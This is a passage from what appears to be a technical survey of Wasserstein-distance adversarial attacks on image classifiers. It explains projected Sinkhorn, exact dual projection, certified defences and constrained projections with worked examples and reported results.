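**Row scaling.** The derivative of the dual with respect to αᵢ is xᵢ minus the current sum of row i. Setting it to zero gives

αᵢ = log xᵢ − log Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ exp(βⱼ).

This rescales each row so that pixel i sends out exactly the mass it has. The equation in the main text of the 2019 paper omits log xᵢ and the minus sign, but the pseudocode includes both. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) gives the full equation.

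**Column update.** In the ordinary Sinkhorn iteration the column totals are known, so this step is another rescaling. Here they are the unknown image z. Let sⱼ = Σᵢ exp(αᵢ)Kᵢⱼ. The column total must equal the projected pixel value:

exp(βⱼ) · sⱼ = wⱼ − γβⱼ.

The unknown βⱼ appears both inside and outside the exponential, so logarithms alone can't isolate it. The Lambert W function, defined as the inverse of t·exp(t), can:

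βⱼ = wⱼ/γ − W((sⱼ/γ) · exp(wⱼ/γ)).

The new pixel value is γ times the W term, which is always positive, so the algorithm never produces negative brightness. But the exponential grows quickly as γ shrinks, and Wu and colleagues ran into numerical overflow when they tried smaller values. They found that computing W took 26% to 32% of the time in each iteration on one of their GPUs.

**Newton step.** No formula gives the best ψ, so the algorithm takes one step of Newton's method:

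ψ → ψ + (Σ CᵢⱼΠᵢⱼ − ε) / Σ Cᵢⱼ²Πᵢⱼ.

If the plan exceeds the transport budget, ψ rises and penalizes long moves more heavily. If the step would make ψ negative, the algorithm halves the step until ψ stays nonnegative.

For a two-pixel image, let x = (0.5, 0.5), w = (0.2, 0.8), ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.2, with a cost of 1 for moving a unit of mass between the pixels. The exact projection moves 0.2 units of mass from the left pixel to the right one, giving (0.3, 0.7). Projected Sinkhorn starts with ψ = 1 and every αᵢ and βⱼ at log(1/2).

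| Update | Result |
|---|---|
| Row scaling | Each pixel keeps 0.366 and sends 0.134 to the other |
| Column update | z = (0.389, 0.836) |
| Newton step | The plan costs 0.329, so ψ rises from 1 to 1.39 |

After the column update, the entries of z add up to more than 1 because changing the columns has disturbed the rows. Repeating the cycle removes the discrepancy, and the values settle at ψ ≈ 1.92 and z ≈ (0.336, 0.664).

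### Local transport plans

Each cycle still works with all n² entries of K. Wong and colleagues reduce this work by letting mass move only within a k × k square, usually 5 × 5, centred on its starting pixel. In colour images, mass also has to stay in its own channel. The work per cycle then falls from order n² to order nk².

| One channel of | Pairs of pixels (n²) | Pairs with 5 × 5 plans (25n) |
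|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 614,656 | 19,600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,048,576 | 25,600 |
| ImageNet, 224 pixels square | about 2.5 billion | about 1.25 million |

The cost matrix shrinks to a single 5 × 5 grid, which the program applies across the image like a convolutional filter. On CIFAR-10, the algorithm typically converged in 30 to 40 cycles. Each cycle took about 0.02 seconds for 100 images on a Titan X graphics card, so projecting the batch once took about 0.6 to 0.8 seconds. At that rate, projecting 10,000 images 400 times each would take roughly seven to nine hours.

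A local plan is still a valid plan, so restricting the moves can't take an image outside the original ball, but it does put some images out of the attacker's reach. Hu and colleagues point out that 5 × 5 plans can't shift an image by more than two pixels.

Wong and colleagues compared several plan sizes. Most performed about equally well, but 3 × 3 plans were too restrictive on MNIST. With them, the attack could not reduce the accuracy of a network certified against L-infinity attacks below 41%, even at a radius of 1.83. Larger plans avoided this problem, so 5 × 5 was a reasonable compromise for these small images.

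### The attack results of 2019

The attack increased the radius during a single run on each image instead of running separately at each radius. For MNIST it started with a radius of 0.3 and multiplied it by 1.1 every ten iterations until the network made a mistake or 200 iterations had passed. For CIFAR-10 it started at 0.001 and multiplied by 1.17, for up to 400 iterations. The radii at which the network first misclassified each image then gave the accuracy at every radius. This saves time, but an MNIST image counted as robust at 0.3 had been attacked for only ten iterations.

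On CIFAR-10, the results at a radius of 0.1 were as follows.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 94.7% | 3% |
| Smaller residual network, certified against L-infinity changes of up to 2/255 | 66% | 61% |
| ResNet18, adversarially trained with this attack | 80.7% | 76% |

A radius of 0.01 was enough to fool the ordinary network on 25% of images. The certified network lost only five percentage points of accuracy at 0.1, although its training didn't include Wasserstein attacks. It was a different and less accurate network, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of L-infinity training.

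On MNIST, the attack fooled an ordinary network 50% of the time at a radius of 0.5 and 94% of the time at a radius of 1. Converting every pixel to pure black or white, which often defeats small L-infinity changes, helped only slightly. A network certified against L-infinity changes of up to 0.1 resisted the attack at considerably larger radii, but its accuracy eventually fell to zero. Only the network adversarially trained with the Wasserstein attack kept some accuracy at every radius tested.

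To reduce the computation needed for that training, Wong and colleagues limited the attack to 50 iterations and increased the radius every five, from 0.1 to as much as 2.1 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.38 on CIFAR-10. Training used the first adversarial example the attack found. The adversarially trained networks had therefore learned to resist attacks that used the same approximate projection as the later tests.

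### Why interval-based certificates fail

A certificate proves that no image in the ball changes the network's prediction. Many certification methods first find the lowest and highest value each pixel can take, then carry these intervals through the network layer by layer.

Suppose an image has a total brightness of 100, so a fully white pixel holds 1% of the mass. Moving that mass to a neighbouring pixel changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of 0.01. Within a ball of radius 0.01, any one white pixel can therefore turn black, or a black pixel beside it can turn white. The intervals cover each pixel's possible values separately, so the box they form includes images in which every white pixel has turned black at once. No useful classifier gives the same answer throughout such a box, so the bounds become vacuous.

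The duality-based certification method that Wong and colleagues examined requires maximizing a linear function over the Wasserstein ball. A simplified version of projected Sinkhorn can do this by holding β fixed. The method still fails because it also needs intervals to bound the network's ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero.

Boxes approximate even L2 balls poorly. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *SDP-CROWN* that the smallest box around an L2 ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. On one CIFAR-10 network, a leading method that relied on such boxes verified robustness for 2.5% of images, while SDP-CROWN, which derives its bounds directly from the ball, did so for 63.5%.

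Levine and Feizi's certified defence, the first for Wasserstein balls, describes the difference between two images by the net flow of mass between neighbouring pixels. For n pixels, this takes about 2n numbers instead of n². If the distance of a move is measured as horizontal plus vertical distance, the Wasserstein distance equals the smallest L1 norm of any flow that turns one image into the other. The defence could therefore use existing certificates for L1 changes instead of intervals.

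Their defence makes thousands of noisy copies of an image by adding random Laplace noise to the flows, then takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. A small change in the flows can shift the vote only by a limited factor. If the winning class has at least a share p of the votes and the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified radius is

(σ/4) · log(p / (1 − p)).

With σ = 0.01, a share of 99.5% certifies a radius of 0.0132. (This formula includes a correction for Euclidean moving costs.)

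Adding noise to the flows also distorts the image less than adding noise to the pixels. Flows within a k × k patch don't change its total brightness, so only flows across its edge contribute to the variance of that total, which is 4kσ² instead of the k²σ² produced by pixel noise. On MNIST, this defence certified half of the images correctly to a radius of at least 0.0132, compared with 0.0062 for the best setting of ordinary pixel noise. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding radius was 0.000223, and the noise reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 77.6%.

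Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) later reused the flows for verification in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*. An image is a linear function of its flow from a fixed reference image, plus a constant, so this function can be merged into the network's first layer to give an equivalent network that takes flows as input. An existing L1 verifier can then certify robustness within a Wasserstein ball.

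The L1 ball includes some flows that would produce negative brightness, so this certificate may understate the robustness radius. Wegel and colleagues add linear constraints that remove those flows, which lets a verifier that always reaches an answer compute the exact radius, but the constraints require more computation. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applies the smoothing defence to single-variable time series instead of images.

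These methods show that certification is possible, but the certified radii reported for smoothing are far smaller than the radii used in attacks. On MNIST, the median radius at which the attack defeated the smoothed classifier was about a hundred times the median certified radius. Levine and Feizi concluded that the field needed better certificates and stronger attacks.

### Staying inside the ball

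Wong and colleagues argued that the approximation in their projection is harmless to the threat model because the algorithm still selects a point within the ball, even though the entropy term changes which point it selects.

The two-pixel example shows why. The final plan moves 0.182 of the mass to the right and 0.018 back to the left. Its cost is the full budget of 0.2, but the net movement, and hence the true distance from the original image, is only 0.164. The Wasserstein distance is the minimum cost of any plan, so it can't exceed the cost of the plan the algorithm finds. Reducing γ to 0.05 almost eliminates the leftward movement and gives (0.300, 0.700), while raising it to 1 gives (0.429, 0.571), which is much closer to the original.

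The argument holds only after the algorithm has converged, because before then the plan may exceed the budget or have the wrong row totals. Hu and colleagues later checked this directly, running the algorithm until the plan was at most 1% over budget and the total mass was within 1% of its correct value. The argument also assumes that the image is not changed afterwards, for example by clipping it to the pixel range.

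Under those conditions, every error the attack finds is inside the ball, but this doesn't guarantee that the attack finds most of the errors there. If the projection keeps pulling images too close to the original, the attack can miss errors near the boundary, and the measured accuracies will be too high.

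## Exact projection onto the Wasserstein ball, and what the approximation had cost

In 2020, Wu and colleagues measured how far inside the ball projected Sinkhorn leaves a point. They generated two random 20 × 20-pixel images, each with a total brightness of 1. The images were 0.797 apart in Wasserstein distance. They projected one image onto balls of radius 0.5 and 1.0 centred on the other, then used a linear-programming solver to compute the exact distance of each result from the centre.

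An exact projection would put the second image at a distance of 0.5 in the first case and leave it at 0.797 in the second.

| Entropy weight γ | Distance after projection, radius 0.5 | Cycles | Distance after projection, radius 1.0 | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.267 | 28 | 0.356 | 21 |
| 0.0002 | 0.402 | 44 | 0.498 | 111 |
| 0.0001 | 0.437 | 205 | 0.555 | 197 |
| 0.00005 | numerical failure | – | numerical failure | – |
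| Exact projection | 0.500 | – | 0.797 | – |

A smaller γ brought the results closer to the correct distances, but the algorithm broke down numerically while the error was still large.

The error comes from the relative size of the two terms that projected Sinkhorn minimises. The squared-distance term is tiny for a normalised image, because 400 pixels share a total brightness of 1. Replacing the second image with uniform grey would add only about 0.0004 to it. At γ = 0.001, the entropy term can change by up to about 0.003, depending on how widely the plan spreads each pixel's mass over its 5 × 5 square. The minimiser is therefore a blurred image near the centre. Larger images worsen the imbalance. Wu and colleagues had to reduce γ to 1/100,000 or less on ImageNet, whereas Wong and colleagues had used 1/1000 on MNIST.

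### Optimising the plan instead of the image

Even checking whether an image lies in the Wasserstein ball means solving a linear program. Wu and colleagues avoid this by running the attack on the transport plan Π. The altered image is the list of column totals, Πᵀ1, and the problem becomes

maximise loss(f(Πᵀ1), y) over Π ≥ 0, subject to Π1 = x and Σ CᵢⱼΠᵢⱼ ≤ b.

The method keeps pixel values on the 0–1 scale instead of normalising the image, so the limit b is ε times the image's total brightness. Checking that a transport plan satisfies the constraints needs only its row totals and one weighted sum. Projected Sinkhorn also had column constraints, which added a multiplier for every pixel. These are no longer needed because the column totals now define the adversarial image.

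The gradient is easy to get too. Raising Πᵢⱼ brightens pixel j regardless of where the mass came from, so the derivative of the loss with respect to Πᵢⱼ is simply its derivative with respect to pixel j. One backpropagation pass gives the gradient for the whole plan. PGD adds a multiple of this gradient to Π, which gives a matrix G, and then projects G onto the allowed plans:

minimise ½ Σ (Πᵢⱼ − Gᵢⱼ)² over Π ≥ 0, subject to Π1 = x and Σ CᵢⱼΠᵢⱼ ≤ b.

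The allowed plans are the overlap of two simpler sets. One contains the non-negative plans with the right row totals, and the other contains every matrix whose transport cost is at most b. Projecting onto either set alone is quick, so Wu and colleagues first tried Dykstra's algorithm, which alternates between the two. Before each projection, it undoes the change made by the previous projection onto the same set. Without that correction, the algorithm would still reach a point in the overlap, but generally not the one nearest to G.

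Dykstra's algorithm converges to the exact projection, but slowly. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, a thesis that extends the paper, Wu (2020) tested it on a 100 × 100 transport plan, enough for an image of only 10 × 10 pixels. The error took a few hundred rounds to begin falling at a steady rate, and that rate was low. An attack would have to run the algorithm again at every iteration.

### Dual projection

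The method that replaced it, dual projection, applies the multiplier recipe to the cost limit alone. For a trial λ, it solves

minimise ½ Σ (Πᵢⱼ − Gᵢⱼ)² + λ(Σ CᵢⱼΠᵢⱼ − b) over Π ≥ 0, subject to Π1 = x.

Completing the square shows that the solution is the projection of G − λC onto the non-negative plans with the right row totals. No constraint links the rows any more, so each row can be projected separately onto the simplex of non-negative entries that add up to xᵢ. The simplex projection works like the L1 projection, by sorting the entries, subtracting the same amount from each and setting negative results to zero.

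Bisection then finds λ as in the general recipe, by comparing the cost of each trial plan with b.

Wu and colleagues also prove where the search can start. The right λ is never larger than

(2 · max|Gᵢⱼ| + max xᵢ) / (smallest cost of moving between two different pixels).

At that value of λ, the entry of G − λC for mass that stays in place exceeds every other entry in its row by at least xᵢ, so the simplex projection leaves all of the row's mass where it is. The transport cost is then zero, and a higher λ can't reduce it further. Because Wu and colleagues scale the gradient so that its largest entry has size 1, the bound is usually between 2 and 3. The search usually takes exactly 15 iterations because that many halvings are needed to shrink the interval from 0 to the bound below their tolerance of 0.0001.

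As an example, a row of three pixels has all its brightness in the first, x = (1, 0, 0), and the cost of moving a unit of brightness is the number of pixels it travels. Only the first row of the transport plan carries mass. A gradient step has changed the plan's first row from (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.3, 0.4), and the budget is 0.2. With λ = 0, the simplex projection subtracts 0.2 from each entry and gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), which costs 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5. This is over budget, so the algorithm searches for λ, with an upper bound of (2 × 0.9 + 1)/1 = 2.8.

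| Trial λ | Row of G − λC | After simplex projection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | (0.9, −1.1, −2.4) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.7 | (0.9, −0.4, −1.0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.35 | (0.9, −0.05, −0.3) | (0.975, 0.025, 0) | 0.025 |
| 0.175 | (0.9, 0.125, 0.05) | (0.875, 0.1, 0.025) | 0.150 |
| 0.0875 | (0.9, 0.2125, 0.225) | (0.7875, 0.1, 0.1125) | 0.325 |
| limit: 0.15 | (0.9, 0.15, 0.1) | (0.85, 0.1, 0.05) | 0.200 |

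The attack's new image is (0.85, 0.1, 0.05). Compared with the result at λ = 0, the projection has taken mass back from the third pixel, where the transport cost per unit is twice as high, and left the second pixel unchanged.

In this example, the nearest plan also gives the nearest image because only one row has mass to move. This isn't true in general, since a pixel can receive mass from several rows, and the Euclidean distance between two plans depends on how that mass is divided among them. Dual projection is therefore exact for plans, in the same sense that rescaling is exact in whitened coordinates. The attack is still sound because its gradient step also uses plans. If the loss were concave, the attack would be guaranteed to find the highest loss in the ball; for a neural network, it converges to a stationary point. To find the nearest image in the 400-pixel test, Wu and colleagues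 had to run a full optimisation over plans, with a dual projection at every step, which gave distances correct to three decimal places.

### How much stronger the attack became

Wu and colleagues attacked the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Wong and colleagues had used, and a standard ResNet-50 on the first 100 ImageNet validation images. All the attacks moved mass within 5 × 5 squares. The table gives adversarial accuracy in per cent.

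| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.001 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.005 | ImageNet, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 98.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 72 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, γ as in 2019 | 96.5 | 78.0 | 93.0 | 85.7 | – |
| Projected Sinkhorn, smallest γ that ran | 95.2 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 65.6 | 38 |
| Dual projection | 63.4 | 1.4 | 30.3 | 3.4 | 7 |

Wong and colleagues needed a radius of 0.1 to reduce a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3%. Dual projection achieved almost the same at a twentieth of that radius. On MNIST at a radius of 0.5, it reduced accuracy to zero, while projected Sinkhorn at its 2019 setting left it at 40.1%. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, but a gap of 31 images is too large to be sampling error.

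The comparison even favours projected Sinkhorn, because only the dual-projection images received a final correction that keeps pixels in range but weakens the attack. Without this correction, dual projection reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0.2% at a radius of 0.005. A Frank-Wolfe attack, which needs no projection, reduced accuracy to 3.7% with the correction, close to the corrected result for dual projection.

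Dual projection, the stronger attack, was also faster. On CIFAR-10, projected Sinkhorn averaged 79 cycles per projection at the smaller γ, compared with 15 for dual projection, and each Sinkhorn cycle took five to seven times as long on the GPU used for the main experiments. A single dual projection was therefore roughly 26 to 37 times faster. The advantage per cycle fell to about a factor of two on ImageNet and disappeared on another GPU.

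These experiments don't isolate the effect of the projection, because the two attacks also used different gradient steps. The projected Sinkhorn attack moved every pixel by the same amount, following the sign of the gradient. The dual-projection attack kept the gradient's relative sizes, so it moved more mass where the loss was more sensitive. In *Improved Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020), Hu and colleagues kept a Sinkhorn-type projection but changed the gradient step, and their attack was also much stronger than the original. Some of the gap in the table therefore probably comes from the gradient step.

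### The pull toward the centre

There is direct evidence that the approximate projection itself limited the attack. On 100 MNIST images with a budget of 0.5, projected Sinkhorn produced images at an average Wasserstein distance of only 0.110 from the originals, so the attack had explored only a small region around the centre of the ball. Dual projection produced images at an average distance of 0.493 before the pixel-range correction.

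The two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5) shows how this happens, again with ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.2. The point (0.4, 0.6) is 0.1 from the original, so an exact projection would not change it. Projected Sinkhorn moves it to (0.439, 0.561), which is 0.061 from the original. If the loss rises with the brightness of the right pixel, each gradient step moves a fixed amount of brightness from left to right. Each projection then cancels part of the progress, and the attack stalls at the distance where the projection cancels the whole step.

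| Brightness moved per step | Final distance with projected Sinkhorn | Final distance with exact projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.136 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 0.198 | 0.200 |

With steps of 0.01, an exact attack reaches the boundary of the ball after 20 iterations. The approximate attack never uses more than 8% of its budget, no matter how many iterations it runs.

Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern on real networks. With step sizes of 0.01 and 0.001, projected Sinkhorn barely reduced accuracy, although dual projection worked best at 0.01 in the same tests. Projected Sinkhorn did make progress with steps of 0.1 and 1.0, which they attribute to the squared-distance term being large enough, far from the centre, to compete with the entropy term. But the loss fluctuated heavily at these step sizes and stayed well below that of the other attacks. A step of 1.0 gave the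 lowest accuracy on the first batch of images but caused numerical overflow on later ones, so they used 0.1 for the main comparison.

This failure is easy to mistake for robustness because the accuracy curve flattens, as it would if the attack had converged. Measuring how much of the budget the final images use would reveal the problem, but it would require solving one linear program per image.

### Perturbations shaped like the image

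Wong and colleagues had noticed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the original picture. Wu and colleagues traced this effect to the entropy term, not the Wasserstein distance.

Their exact attack produced perturbations that moved only a few pixels and showed no outlines. Their Frank-Wolfe attack also has an entropy term, and when they raised its weight from 0.001 to as much as 10, the outlines appeared. Since the distance and the network stayed the same, this is good evidence that the entropy term caused the outlines.

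A heavy entropy term makes each pixel spread its mass evenly over its neighbours. In a region of uniform brightness, each pixel receives as much as it sends, so nothing visible changes. At an edge, the bright side sends more than it receives. If every pixel in the row (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) sends 10% of its mass to each neighbour, the result is (1, 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), and the perturbation is zero everywhere except at the edge. The perturbation would therefore outline the image's edges in much the same place whatever the network had learned.

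The outlines were clearest when Wu and colleagues ran projected Sinkhorn with a step of 0.01 for 1,000 iterations. At a step of 0.1, the perturbations were often just blurry, though much denser than those of the exact attack.

### Later Wasserstein attacks

PGD on this ball can also use pixel flows as coordinates instead of transport plans. In 2021, Wegel and colleagues ran it on the flows from their verification method, where the projection is a fast one onto an L1 ball. With both attacks limited to 30 iterations, theirs took about 1/160 as long per image as Wong and colleagues' attack. It was not stronger, since its adversarial examples were about 1.2 times as far from the originals. They did not compare it with dual projection, and they described these as first experiments.

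Most attacks from 2025 and 2026 instead use the Wasserstein distance between datasets, with one budget shared by all the inputs. If each input moves to a single new position, the constraint limits the average distance moved (or the average of some power of it), and the attacker no longer has to find a transport plan between pixels. The attacker still has to decide how to divide the budget among the inputs.

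*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) alters input price paths to attack neural networks that choose trades to offset financial risk. Its basic attack takes larger steps on paths where the loss has a larger gradient. A variant writes each perturbation as a budget multiplied by a direction and updates the two separately, so it can shift budget between paths. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) divides the budget between training batches, giving more to batches on which the model is more sensitive. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* also allows an attack to split an input's probability mass among several altered versions. It collects candidates from existing attacks, then solves for the split with the highest expected loss. With the same candidates and budget, this split can't give a lower expected loss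 than using one candidate per input, because putting all the mass on one candidate is also allowed.

*Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2026) returns to transport plans between pixels, with one budget for the whole dataset, and deliberately keeps the entropy term. Common losses have steeper gradients on inputs the model already misclassifies, so an attack that maximises the average loss tends to use the shared budget to push those inputs further into the wrong class. In a two-dimensional example, the entropy term restrained this tendency, and the attack instead moved points just across the decision boundary. This reason for keeping the term doesn't apply to attacks on single images, where the budget isn't shared between inputs.

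Their algorithm replaces the loss with a linear approximation, so the column multipliers are known in advance. Each cycle then needs only the row scaling and the Newton step, without the Lambert W function. On linear classifiers that separated the MNIST digits 0 from 1 and 3 from 8, the algorithm caused more errors than the one-step fast gradient sign method for the same average absolute change, especially when that change was small.

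That is a weak baseline, because changing every pixel with a non-zero gradient equally is wasteful when the measure is total change. The theory also covers less than the name suggests. Bertolace and colleagues prove that their plan-based problem matches the original one when every move between different pixels has the same cost. In that case, the distance a pixel's mass travels makes no difference, and the budget reduces to an L1 limit. None of this newer work replaces dual projection for attacks on single images with a true transport cost.

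## Keeping the projected input valid: pixel range, brightness and combined constraints

An altered image must stay within the threat model's budget and the pixel range and, under a transport distance, keep the original's total brightness. The projection should therefore find the nearest point that meets all of these constraints. Many attacks instead project onto each constraint's set in turn. Outside the L-infinity case, this usually misses the nearest point and can produce an image that violates at least one constraint.

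### Two constraints in the plane

Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, each between 0 and 1. The budget is the half-plane a − 2b ≥ 0.6, which stands in for one flat face of a larger ball. The two constraints overlap in a triangle with corners (0.6, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.2). A large gradient step has landed at (−0.2, 2.1).

Clipping to the pixel range gives (0, 1). Projecting that onto the half-plane gives (0.52, −0.04), whose second pixel is below 0 and therefore invalid. Clipping again gives (0.52, 0), which breaks the budget because 0.52 is less than 0.6. If the attack keeps alternating between projecting and clipping, the point moves towards (0.6, 0), closing a fifth of the remaining gap in each round.

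That corner is feasible, but the nearest feasible point is (0.8, 0.1). Suppose the second pixel was black in the original image and the loss rises with its brightness. Alternation then returns the pixel to black and loses all the progress, while exact projection leaves it at 0.1, half the maximum of 0.2 that the triangle allows.

Projecting onto the half-plane first would have given (0.8, 0.1) immediately. But neither order works from every starting point, since one pass from (1.5, 1) ends outside the triangle either way.

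According to *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026), alternating projections usually don't converge to the nearest point unless the sets are affine subspaces, such as whole lines or planes. Budgets and pixel ranges have boundaries, so they are not affine subspaces.

### Dykstra's algorithm

The remedy is Dykstra's algorithm, which Wu and colleagues had tried on transport plans. Call the sets A and B, and let x be the current point. The corrections p and q, which record what each projection removed, start at zero. One round is

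y = proj_A(x + p), then p ← x + p − y,

x = proj_B(y + q), then q ← y + q − x.

In the example, A is the pixel range and B is the half-plane.

| Round | Plain alternation: after clipping, after budget | Dykstra: after clipping, after budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1), (0.52, −0.04) | (0, 1), (0.52, −0.04) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0), (0.536, −0.032) | (0.32, 1), (0.776, 0.088) |
| 3 | (0.536, 0), (0.549, −0.026) | (0.776, 0.148), (0.8, 0.1) |
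| Limit | (0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.1) |

The sum x + p + q equals the starting point after every round. Once the algorithm converges, p points straight out of A and q straight out of B, which is the condition for x to be the nearest point that lies in both A and B. Moving from x towards the starting point would then break a constraint. In this example, p ends at zero and q at (−1, 2), and adding them to x gives the starting point (−0.2, 2.1).

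Dykstra proved convergence for convex cones in 1983, and later work extended the proof to general convex sets. *On the finitary content of Dykstra's cyclic projections algorithm* (2023) points out that the method needs only the projection onto each set. An attack with a nuclear-norm budget could therefore combine the singular-value projection with an ordinary clip. For three or more constraints, *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses variants that compute the projections in parallel, which suits GPUs.

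The algorithm is slow on transport plans and can also stall. If the example starts ten times as far from the triangle, at (−9.2, 20.1), the nearest feasible point is still (0.8, 0.1). But the output stays at (0.52, −0.04) for 18 rounds while only the stored corrections change. A program that stops when the output stops changing would return this point, an image with a negative pixel.

Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Dykstra's algorithm* that the algorithm can stall for an arbitrarily long time for a line and a square. *Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm* (2025) offers a way to skip these stalls when all the sets have flat faces.

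### L1 budgets and the pixel range

There is a faster exact projection onto the set of inputs that satisfy both an L1 budget and the pixel range. Croce and Hein (2021) derived it in *Mind the Box* after noticing that existing L1 versions of PGD projected onto the L1 ball and then clipped the result to the pixel range.

Let xᵢ be the original pixel and uᵢ its value after the gradient step. The room γᵢ is how far the pixel can move in that direction before it reaches black or white, so it is 1 − xᵢ for a brightening pixel and xᵢ for a darkening one. The projected change has size

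max(0, min(|uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, γᵢ)).

As in the ordinary L1 projection, λ is the value that makes the sizes of the pixel changes add up to ε, or zero if they already add up to ε or less. We can find λ by sorting the values of λ at which each pixel's change reaches zero or the limit set by the pixel range, so the computation takes about as long as the ordinary projection.

Suppose a step brightens three pixels by (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the budget is 0.4. The first pixel can brighten by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum value, while the other two are well below it.

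| Method | Projected changes | Budget used | Euclidean distance from the step's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 projection, then clip | (0.10, 0.05, 0) | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Clip, then L1 projection | (0.067, 0.267, 0.067) | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Exact projection | (0.10, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.40 | 0.50 |

All three results are feasible, but the usual order leaves more than half the budget unused. The L1 projection allocates most of the budget to the first pixel, and clipping then removes it without reallocating any to the other two.

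Croce and Hein proved that projecting and then clipping never ends farther from the original in L1 distance than exact projection. It ends closer whenever clipping changes the projected point and exact projection would have used the full budget. In simulated attack steps, this shortfall in distance was largest when a step changed fewer than 50 pixel values. SLIDE, an L1 attack that Tramèr and Boneh introduced in 2019, was badly affected because it changes only about 31 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image per step.

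They also ran several attacks with each projection, keeping everything else the same. The exact projection gave higher loss and lower accuracy in almost every case. The improvement was slight for the older attacks, SLIDE and the one by Maini and colleagues, and would not have made them strong on its own. They saw a larger improvement with their own attack, L1-APGD, which also adapts its steps as it runs.

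The complete L1-APGD attack was clearly stronger than SLIDE. In 2021 tests on CIFAR-10, with 100 iterations and a budget of 12, it reduced the accuracy of one L2-trained network to 27.1%, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE. For a network trained against L-infinity attacks, accuracy fell to 13.1% under L1-APGD and 19.7% under SLIDE. An ensemble of attacks built around L1-APGD reduced the accuracy of a network by Maini and colleagues to 46.5%, compared with the published figure of 53.0%.

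The pixel range matters even for L1 attacks that don't use gradients. One such attack in the ensemble, Square Attack, tries random changes. Clipping its candidates to the pixel range gave poor results under an L1 budget, so Croce and Hein enlarged each proposed change and projected the result exactly onto the overlap of the L1 ball and the pixel range.

### Adding a cap on each pixel

L1 attacks tend to make large changes to a few pixels. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat tested whether the attacks still work when no colour value of any pixel may change by more than a cap c.

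The cap is easy to add to the projection because it only reduces the room γᵢ to c wherever it was larger. Shirian and colleagues find λ by bisection between zero and the largest proposed change. They use this projection in three attacks: L1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN. FMN searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

The tests used six ordinarily trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet. In all 18 combinations, at least one cap of 32/255 or tighter kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate. At the tightest such cap for each combination, the median attack kept 97% of its success rate. The largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled.

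Applying the cap only after the attack finished was far less successful. The table gives attack success rates on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 16/255.

| Attack | Projection at every step | Clip at the end |
|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | 92.2% | 46.7% |
| FMN | 91.9% | 3.8% |

Both versions satisfy the same constraints, but projecting at every step lets the attack make up for what the cap removes by changing the input more elsewhere. The final clip probably weakens FMN more because FMN stops just past the decision boundary, where almost any reduction in the perturbation restores the correct label.

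The 97% figure needs careful interpretation because the uncapped attacks sometimes missed adversarial examples that existed. On one ImageNet network, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped set contains the capped one, so a perfect search would have succeeded at least as often without the cap. SLIDE's uncapped runs also used its original projection, so its comparison changes both the cap and the projection.

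Results varied more on adversarially trained networks. On two networks trained against L-infinity attacks, L1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success at every cap that Shirian and colleagues tried. On a network trained against L1 attacks, the attack kept 97% of its success at a cap of 32/255.

Shirian and Vadaei's companion attack, *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026), combines a total L1 budget with limits that differ from pixel to pixel. By default, it uses sequential projection, which doesn't generally give the nearest valid point.

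### Brightness and the Wasserstein ball

Wong and colleagues define their Wasserstein ball on normalised images, so it ignores total brightness. In 2020, Hu and colleagues exploited this by dividing the pixel values of every MNIST test image by 30. Each dimmed image was at distance zero from its original, but the network that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained misclassified 86% of the dimmed images.

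The original attack never exploited this loophole, because its code rescaled each result to the original image's brightness. The fault lay in the written threat model, which counted the dimmed images as valid. Hu and colleagues' corrected ball is

{x′ : W(x, x′) ≤ ε, Σx′ᵢ = Σxᵢ, 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1},

where W is the Wasserstein distance after normalising. For a colour image, the brightness condition has to hold in each channel separately. A single total for the whole image would let an attacker dim the red channel and brighten the blue one at no cost.

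The pixel range caused a second problem. Clipping, which Hu and colleagues call clamping, removes brightness from any pixel that the attack has pushed past white. Normalising the clipped image to measure its distance then in effect spreads the lost brightness across all the remaining pixels, including distant ones.

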